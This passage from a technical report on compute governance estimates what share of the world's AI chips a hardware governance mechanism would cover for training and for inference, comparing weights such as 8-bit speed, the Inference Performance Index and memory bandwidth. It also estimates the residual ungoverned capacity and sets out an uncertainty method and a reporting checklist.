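|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 |
| Google TPU7x | 8,192 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 |
| AMD MI355X | 128 |
| AMD MI350X | 32 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 |

A large run proves that a chip can be used at that scale. Companies choose what to submit, so a small run is very weak evidence that a chip can't be used in a larger one. Rubin's figure of 1,024 reflects how new the chip is. AMD's small runs are harder to interpret. Hardwareluxx attributes them partly to the current generation's links between servers, which AMD plans to replace in its next one. If so, the limit is partly physical, and AMD's chips should get a lower training weight than their peak speed implies. One published pretraining run on several thousand MI300Xs or MI355Xs would settle the question.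 Software is also still improving, and has made AMD's existing hardware about 20% faster and Nvidia's 20% to 85% faster.

Although the TPU v6e is labelled inference-optimised, it easily passes the training cut-off and fails the inference cut-off because it has 32 GB of memory. However, Google can link up to 256 v6e chips, which together hold about 8 TB, plenty for Kimi K3. The memory limit therefore affects how the v6e is deployed, and the chip should count for inference as well. The v5e is similar but weaker. Kimi K3's weights alone require 88 v5e chips, which Google also links in groups of up to 256.

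For Trainium, the number format matters more than the classification. A Trainium3 has nearly the same 16-bit speed as a Trainium2 but almost twice the 8-bit speed. It counts as 0.68 of an H100 at 16 bits and 1.27 at 8 bits. The right figure depends on the format developers use for large runs on the chip, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published much about that. Anthropic has called Amazon its primary training partner, which is good reason to keep Trainium in the training count under either format.

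### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with Broadcom to run its own models. It has nearly twice the bandwidth of a GB300, three quarters of the memory and about two thirds of the dense 8-bit speed. (Tom's Hardware compares Jalapeño's 3.4 petaFLOP/s with 10 for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, but 10 matches the usual figure with sparsity.)

Weighting chips by bandwidth counts one Jalapeño as 1.9 GB300s, more than twice its relative throughput in OpenAI's own tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that Jalapeño delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times as much throughput per kilowatt as Nvidia's systems, but that the GB300 produced 20% to 25% more per chip. On that workload, a Jalapeño is therefore worth a little over 0.8 of a GB300.

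The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, with one token predicted at a time. With much longer conversations, the extra bandwidth would help Jalapeño more, but its smaller memory would fill sooner. Nvidia's systems usually predict several tokens at once, and Jalapeño's efficiency advantage fell to about 1.5 times against a GB300 set up that way. OpenAI reported all of these results itself, from the first version of the chip.

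It is uncertain whether Jalapeño can train models. Tom's Hardware doubts that its fast 4-bit format is precise enough, but its 8-bit speed is 1.7 times an H100's. At that speed and 30% utilisation, about 6,200 chips, or roughly three of OpenAI's 2,048-chip pods, could perform 10²⁶ operations in six months, so the chip is fast enough. However, it lacks training software, and there is no evidence that several pods can work on one model. OpenAI could also use the chip to generate attempts for reinforcement learning with few changes.

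For now, Jalapeño's classification makes almost no difference, because production will increase gradually during 2027. The chip should enter the inference denominator as OpenAI installs it. It should enter the training denominator once OpenAI or anyone else reports a large training run on it, or publishes a 16-bit speed and a network design suited to such a run.

### Groq and Cerebras

The first Groq LPU has about 230 MB of on-chip memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 300 of them. Caballo Compute estimates each LPU's bandwidth at 80 TB/s, which would give them the combined bandwidth of 7,300 H100s, although the model's weights would fit on one H100.

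For training, memory is the limit. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, so the same model would occupy nearly 5,000 Groq chips before the system stored any intermediate results. For inference, a group of chips large enough to hold the model is very fast, so it makes sense to count complete systems with measured throughput. Nvidia has since absorbed much of Groq's staff and technology in a $20 billion deal, and plans to sell a later version of the chip, the Groq 3, alongside its own GPUs. In a group that includes GPUs, their larger memory can hold the KV cache and most of the weights, and finding out what the Groq chips add would require measuring the combined system.

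Cerebras also uses on-chip memory but makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. One WSE-3 is worth 6,300 H100s by bandwidth, 126 by arithmetic speed and 0.55 by memory capacity, and no average of these figures would be meaningful. The arithmetic figure may assume sparsity, which an analyst should check first. An operator with a model larger than 44 GB has to spread it over several wafers or stream the weights from a separate memory unit, as sgopaluni describes in *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*. Cerebras trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on its previous generation in 2023, so training is possible. The limit is deployment, since nobody has published a frontier-scale run. OpenAI already uses Cerebras for inference, so the company's systems are relevant to the inference denominator.

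Adding these chips to a worldwide share requires an estimate of how many exist, as well as better classification. Epoch AI's sales data omit chips from Groq and Cerebras, along with Intel's Gaudi, Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and Tesla's Dojo. Until there is an estimate, the share should carry a note naming the missing designers.

### Chips for prefill only

Prefill is usually compute-bound, so a designer can save money by giving a prefill chip cheaper memory. Nvidia announced such a chip, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025. It has 30 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit compute and 128 GB of GDDR7, the type of memory found in gaming cards. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, called it a game changer because hardware specialised for each phase would let operators get the full benefit of separating prefill from decode.

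A current denominator should include zero CPX chips, because there is no evidence that the original CPX ever shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reports that the CPX was absent from Nvidia's March 2026 presentation and that the Groq 3 appeared instead. *Rubin CPX* describes the CPX as cancelled. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of day this year* cites a Korean report that Nvidia had not ordered the circuit boards and memory needed for production.

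The design still shows how a bandwidth weight can fail. Adding CPX chips to a Vera Rubin rack would have raised its 4-bit speed from 3.6 to 8.0 exaFLOP/s (122%) and its bandwidth from 1.4 to 1.7 PB/s (21%). A bandwidth weight would miss most of the gain for a workload of mostly long new prompts, while an arithmetic weight would exaggerate the gain for agents that reuse nearly all of their input from a cache. Measuring the whole rack is the reliable method, because a prefill chip is useful only with enough decode chips beside it.

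The balance between prefill and decode changes with the model and the length of the conversation, so an operator with chips specialised for one phase will often have some of them idle. This is one reason OpenAI designed Jalapeño to handle every phase.

Prefill chips may become common. *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill* describes a new version with 168 GB of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and mass production in early 2027. Nvidia has not confirmed this. HBM4 would give the chip much more bandwidth, so weighting chips by bandwidth would undercount it less. Huawei's 950PR is the more pressing case because its memory is slower. Once China has large numbers of that chip, estimates of inference share that cover China should give results by both bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

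## Calculating and reporting both coverage shares

Suppose every Nvidia Blackwell chip had a working governance mechanism and no other chip did. In mid-2026, training coverage would have been about 50%, which was Blackwell's share of the world's peak 8-bit speed. Inference coverage, weighted by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI), would have been 73%, which was Blackwell's share of the world's capacity for serving AI agents. Both shares are Epoch AI estimates from *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

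Blackwell chips had the same total arithmetic speed as all other chips combined but supplied 73% of agentic inference capacity, so they provided 2.7 times as much per unit of compute (73 ÷ 27). A single GB300 provides 3.2 times as much per unit of compute as an H200, because it has eight times the inference capacity and 2.5 times the arithmetic speed. The ratio for all Blackwell chips is lower partly because the other chips include Google's TPU v7, which alone provided 14% of the world's agentic capacity. If the TPU v7 also carried the mechanism, inference coverage would be 87%.

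### Recalculating with memory bandwidth

Weighting by memory bandwidth requires an estimate of how many Blackwell chips there are. Epoch AI counts 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, each with 72 GPUs and 576 TB/s of bandwidth. That is about 3.5 million GPUs and 27.6 million TB/s. If these were all the Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI's world total of 70 million TB/s is also for the end of 2025, the other chips had 42.4 million TB/s.

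The world then had about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Half of that is 16.5 million, or 6.6 million Blackwell GPUs at 2.5 H100-equivalents each. At 8 TB/s each, those GPUs have 52.8 million TB/s of memory bandwidth. The stock of other chips also grew to 16.5 million H100-equivalents. If the added chips had the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as Google's TPU v7, the other chips had about 58.4 million TB/s in total.

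| Date and measure | Blackwell | Other chips | Blackwell's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, H100-equivalents (millions) | 8.5 | 11.5 | 43% |
| End of 2025, bandwidth (million TB/s) | 27.6 | 42.4 | 39% |
| Mid-2026, H100-equivalents (millions) | 16.5 | 16.5 | 50% |
| Mid-2026, bandwidth (million TB/s) | 52.8 | 58.4 | 47% |

Coverage by bandwidth is therefore about 47%. The IPI and bandwidth are both reasonable weights for inference, but replacing arithmetic speed with the IPI raises coverage by 23 percentage points, while replacing it with bandwidth lowers coverage by about three.

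The estimate depends on the date of the 70 million TB/s total. Bandwidth has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so if the total is for the first quarter of 2026, the figure for the end of 2025 would be only about 49 million TB/s. The other chips would then average 1.9 TB/s per H100-equivalent, which is lower than the ratio for nearly every chip in the inventory. If the total is for the end of 2025, the average is 3.7 TB/s, which fits the inventory much better.

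A three-point drop is also smaller than the likely error in the sales estimates, but there is good reason to trust its direction. A Blackwell chip has 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent. H100s, H200s and H20s all have more, and their combined bandwidth is about 8.8 million TB/s higher than it would be at Blackwell's ratio. Among widely sold chips, only Google's TPU v6e has a much lower ratio than Blackwell. Offsetting the surplus would take about 6.4 million v6e chips, and the January 2026 inventory could have included at most 2.8 million.

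Most of the drop comes from the H20. Without the 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China, bandwidth coverage would return to about 50%.

### Why the two shares differ

The gap between the two shares follows a general rule. Let pᵢ be the fraction of the world's training capacity that chip type i provides, gᵢ its governed fraction, and rᵢ its inference weight divided by its training weight. E[ ] is the average over all chip types, weighted by pᵢ.

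Training coverage is the average governed fraction:

**training coverage = Σ pᵢgᵢ = E[g]**

Multiplying a chip type's training capacity by rᵢ converts it to inference capacity, so:

**inference coverage = Σ pᵢrᵢgᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢrᵢ = E[rg] ÷ E[r]**

Subtracting one from the other gives:

**inference coverage − training coverage = (E[rg] − E[r]E[g]) ÷ E[r] = Cov(r, g) ÷ E[r]**

Cov(r, g) is the covariance of r and g, which is positive if governed chips tend to have more inference capacity per unit of training capacity than ungoverned chips. Dividing by E[r] removes the units, so the result is the same whether r is measured in terabytes per operation or relative to an H200.

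In the Blackwell example, with the average set to 1, r is 1.46 for Blackwell and 0.54 for the other chips. E[rg] is 0.5 × 1.46 = 0.73 and E[r]E[g] is 0.50, so the difference is 0.23, as expected. In the earlier example of a million governed H100s and a million ungoverned H20s, an H20 has about eight times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100. The governed chips have the lower ratio, so the covariance is negative, and the formula gives the 41-point drop from 87% to 46%.

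When an analyst divides the world's chips into two groups, the gap between training and inference coverage is the difference between the groups' governed fractions, multiplied by the gap that would exist if one group were fully governed and the other not at all. If the mechanism worked on 90% of Blackwell chips and 20% of the others, the gap would be 0.7 × 23, or about 16 percentage points, with training coverage at 55% and inference coverage at 71%.

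Similar arithmetic and bandwidth shares do not prove that a mechanism covers all chip types evenly. For example, a mechanism on every Blackwell chip and no other chips covers 50% of arithmetic and 47% of bandwidth. The shares are close because Blackwell's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic is close to the average for all chips.

The same rule helps a reader who has only the training share and wants to know how far the inference share could be from it. The gap cannot be larger than:

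**(standard deviation of r ÷ E[r]) × √(C × (1 − C))**

Here C is the training coverage, and the square root is the largest possible standard deviation of g. With two groups, the first factor is 0.46 for the IPI. If training coverage were 95%, the gap could be at most 0.46 × 0.22, or 10 points, so inference coverage would be at least 85%. A breakdown by individual chip type would show more variation in r and so give a wider limit. The limit is widest at 50% coverage and narrows towards 0% and 100%.

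### The capacity left for training

A percentage does not show what someone could do with the ungoverned chips. Residual capacity does, because it is an absolute amount:

**residual capacity = total capacity × (1 − coverage share)**

With 33 million H100-equivalents in the world and 50% training coverage, 16.5 million are ungoverned. One way to judge that amount is to compare it with the size of a training run. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate in July 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

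The run needs about 161,000 H100s to finish in 90 days (7.78 million seconds), assuming 40% utilisation and rounding the H100's 16-bit speed to 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilisation, it would need 214,000. Allowing 180 days instead would halve the number of chips needed.

The ungoverned chips could therefore support about 100 such runs at once. Training coverage would have to exceed 99.5% to leave too few ungoverned chips worldwide for even one run.

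Frontier runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. On that trend, a frontier run one year after Grok 4 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 800,000 H100s for 90 days. The ungoverned chips could supply about 20 such runs. Residual capacity can therefore fall when measured in frontier runs even as it rises in H100-equivalents. Only the rise in H100-equivalents matters for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations.

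#### Who owns the ungoverned chips

A developer needs the chips in one place, or in a few places with fast links between them. The typical AI data centre, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, would take about 145 days to complete the 90-day run. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, enough for nine such runs at once, but its chips are GB200s and GB300s, which are governed in this example.

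The best breakdown of ownership is for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, though another Epoch AI summary gives about two thirds. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from its own TPUs. Epoch AI cannot identify the individual owners of a significant minority of the world's compute.

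| Ungoverned chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips outside China | 4.3 | 27 |
| Google's TPUs | almost 4 | almost 25 |
| Amazon's own chips | 1.9 | 12 |
| Chips that Chinese companies bought officially | 1.1 | 7 |
| AMD chips | 1.0 | 6 |

(The rows come from different editions of the data, so they add up to slightly more than the 11.5 million estimated earlier.)

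The importance of the residual depends on whom the mechanism is meant to constrain. Google's TPUs are a large gap if the aim is to make every large run visible, but they hardly matter if it is to limit Chinese developers. For that aim, the important gap is the 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which are mainly Huawei's chips and the weaker models that Nvidia designed for China. None are Blackwell chips, so coverage among these official purchases would be close to 0% under any weight, compared with 43% by arithmetic and 39% by bandwidth worldwide.

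Smuggling adds to China's ungoverned capacity. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate with significant uncertainty that over 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. If 100,000 of them were H100s in one cluster, they could complete the run in about 145 days. Any smuggled Blackwell chips would carry the mechanism, and detecting smuggled chips is one of the main purposes of location verification.

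The company that owns a chip may also not be the one using it. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. An authority can use a table of owners to identify whom it could ask for records, but it also needs the rental contracts to find out who could start a run.

### The capacity left for serving models

For inference, the equivalent of counting training runs is estimating how many tokens or agents the ungoverned chips could serve. Epoch AI made this kind of estimate for Kimi K2.6 running on the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. The model has a trillion parameters, which occupy 500 GB at 4 bits each.

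The calculation compares the time a rack of 72 GPUs needs for arithmetic with the time it needs for moving data, when each user sends a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. To produce 1,000 tokens for each user, the rack also has to read the weights 1,000 times, which takes about 870 milliseconds however many users there are, and read the KV cache, which takes about half a millisecond per user. A serving system can process one batch's prompts while it generates another batch's answers, so arithmetic and data movement overlap, and the slower of the two limits throughput. Above about 870 users, arithmetic is slower, and throughput levels off at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 tokens per second.

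Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its throughput model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a similar language model, and found that the runs achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, a GB200 rack's throughput falls to about 400,000 tokens per second. All 48,000 racks together would produce roughly 20 billion output tokens per second. The total falls to 500 million when each request has 128,000 input tokens.

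This estimate covers only Blackwell chips, the governed ones in this example, although Epoch AI presents it as an estimate of global capacity. The other chips' capacity therefore has to be scaled from the Blackwell figure. At the end of 2025, the other chips had 1.35 times as much arithmetic speed as Blackwell. If Blackwell already supplied 2.7 times as much inference per unit of compute, the other chips could serve half as many tokens as Blackwell. If capacity is scaled by bandwidth instead, they could serve 1.5 times as many.

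| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Blackwell (output tokens per second) | Other chips, scaled by the IPI | Other chips, scaled by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 10 billion | 31 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3 billion | 9 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 250 million | 770 million |

The two estimates of residual capacity differ by a factor of three. The bandwidth column is probably too high for long requests, because the weights of Kimi K2.6 leave little of the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight H100s for caches. The IPI column is less reliable for short requests, because Epoch AI designed the index around very long conversations.

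Even the lower figures are large. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, probably counting both input and output. Epoch AI converts this to about 130 million output tokens per second, assuming eight input tokens for each output token. On short requests, the ungoverned chips could produce about 75 times that output with a trillion-parameter model. On long requests, 250 million tokens per second would keep about 7 million agents running at 35 tokens per second each, and 770 million would support 22 million agents.

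By mid-2026 both groups of chips had grown. If throughput per H100-equivalent stayed the same within each group, the ungoverned chips could serve about 360 million output tokens per second on long requests when estimated using the IPI, or 1.1 billion using bandwidth.

In the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart reports an estimate by Jason Li that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. At 99% coverage, the uncovered 1% could run 300,000 to 1.7 million agents, equivalent to 1.4 to 7.2 million full-time employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 1% would be 19 million. Li based the estimate on memory shipments, so an analyst should combine it with a coverage share weighted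 by memory capacity.

### Carrying uncertainty through both shares

The number of chips sold, the number retired and the number with a working mechanism are all uncertain. Errors in them affect both shares at once, so the analyst should calculate the two shares together. A Monte Carlo simulation does this by repeating the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs:

1. Draw a number of chips sold for each type. Where several estimates rest on the same assumption, such as an Nvidia price, draw that assumption once and use it for all of them.
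2. Draw a retirement rate for each generation and subtract the retired chips.
3. Draw the fraction of the remaining chips on which the mechanism works.
4. Calculate training coverage, inference coverage, their difference and the residual capacity from this one set of draws.
5. After many repetitions, report the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

You et al. already use this method to estimate chip sales. For Huawei in 2025, they sample the chips' speeds as well as their number, because published 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s. They estimate sales of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

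Independent errors tend to cancel out, but errors from a shared assumption do not. Suppose an estimate adds up ten equal quarters, each uncertain by 20%. The total is uncertain by about 6% if the errors are independent, but by the full 20% if they all come from one wrong price. An analyst who draws each quarter's error separately when the quarters share an assumption will therefore report too narrow a range.

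The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the Blackwell example:

| Change | Training coverage | Inference coverage (IPI) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| Blackwell capacity 20% lower relative to other chips | 44% | 68% |
| Blackwell capacity 25% higher relative to other chips | 56% | 77% |
| Owners have retired 10% of the other chips | 53% | 75% |
| Installation takes one quarter, and only installed chips count | 47% | 70% |
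| Mechanism works on 90% of Blackwell chips | 45% | 66% |
| Blackwell delivers half its modelled throughput, other chips all of theirs | 50% | 57% |
| Other chips deliver half their modelled throughput, Blackwell all of its | 50% | 84% |

(The installation row assumes that Blackwell makes up 62% of the chips still waiting, the same as its share of the capacity sold in the first half of 2026.)

Sales errors have a limited effect on the shares because the governed chips are in both the numerator and the denominator. For small errors:

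**change in coverage ≈ C × (1 − C) × relative error in the ratio of governed to ungoverned capacity**

A 10% error in that ratio moves the share by 2.5 points at 50% coverage, but by only half a point at 95%. That half point is still a tenth of the uncovered 5%, so the uncovered capacity can be quite uncertain even when the share looks precise.

An error in the estimate for an ungoverned chip type matters in proportion to that type's share of total compute. You et al. estimate the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2 to 3 million, which is a wide range, but using either end instead of the middle changes training coverage by only half a percentage point.

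Coverage is proportional to the fraction of chips on which the governance mechanism works, which may be the least certain input. All 6.6 million Blackwell GPUs in the mid-2026 total can carry out attestation, but Nvidia's monitoring service reached only a little over 100,000 GPUs in November 2026. Even if all of those were Blackwell chips, they would make up about 1.5% of the total. Counting only them as governed would reduce coverage from 50% to 0.8% by arithmetic and from 73% to 1.1% by the IPI.

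The difference between the shares is often more certain than either share alone. In the two rows that change Blackwell's capacity, training coverage ranges from 44% to 56% and inference coverage from 68% to 77%, but the gap stays between 22 and 24 points. Subtracting opposite ends of the two ranges would wrongly suggest a gap of anywhere from 13 to 33 points.

The last two rows of the table concern the weight and are better reported as separate scenarios than included in the simulation. Most chips other than the GB300 have no measurements to compare with the index, so a probability for either scenario would be little more than a guess.

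### A model reporting table

The table below shows the Blackwell example, with the mechanism working on 90% of the chips. The ranges allow for a ratio of governed to ungoverned capacity that is 20% lower or 25% higher, and for a mechanism that works on 81% to 99% of Blackwell chips. These errors are assumed to be independent and are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is a shortcut for a full simulation.

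| Item | Training | Inference, by IPI | Inference, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect large pretraining runs | Limit the number of long-running agents | Check the IPI result with public specifications |
| Status | Hypothetical | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |
| Chips counted | Sold worldwide by mid-2026, including those not yet installed or already retired | Same | Same |
| Governed chips | Blackwell chips that pass a test of the mechanism | Same | Same |
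| Weight | Peak dense 8-bit speed | Modelled agentic throughput | HBM bandwidth |
| Total capacity | 33 million H100-equivalents | 100 (index total) | 111 million TB/s |
| Coverage share | 45% (38% to 52%) | 66% (58% to 73%) | 43% (36% to 49%) |
| Residual capacity | 18 million H100-equivalents | 34 | 64 million TB/s |
| Equivalent activity | About 110 runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 90 days | About 460 million output tokens per second, with 128,000 input tokens per request | About 1.2 billion output tokens per second on the same requests |
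| Main scenario outside the range | 4-bit speed, if developers adopt it for large runs | Different shortfalls from modelled throughput | Work that depends on arithmetic, such as prefill |
| Chips left out | Groq, Cerebras, Intel, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla | Same | Same |

A published version should also give the edition of each dataset and the calculation for each chip type, so that readers can substitute their own weights. When new data appear, the author should update the number of governed chips and the world total together. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. In this example, all of them would be ungoverned, and they would be enough for 12 more of the 90-day runs.

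### A checklist for judging a published figure

- Find the weight. A figure in H100-equivalents measures arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI describes such conversions as approximate and "most accurate for model training".
- Ask which activity the author wants to constrain, and whether the weight matches it.
- Compare the dates of the governed chips and the total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world total as of January 2026. Dividing the 16.5 million Blackwell H100-equivalents of mid-2026 by that total would give 110% coverage.
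- Check whether the denominator includes every chip in the world or only those that a law requires to carry the mechanism.
- Look for the evidence that the mechanism works. Chips that have the feature, chips whose owners have switched it on and chips that have passed a recent check can be very different in number.
- Confirm that all speeds are dense and in the same number format.
- Recalculate the share with a second inference weight. If the IPI and bandwidth results are on opposite sides of a target, the author should not claim that inference coverage has met it.
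- Convert the uncovered percentage into chips, then into training runs or agents. Find out who owns those chips and whether they could connect enough of them.
- See whether the range includes failed mechanisms as well as sales errors. A range based on sales alone will usually be too narrow.
- Read the list of missing chips. If they are ungoverned, the true share is lower than the published one.
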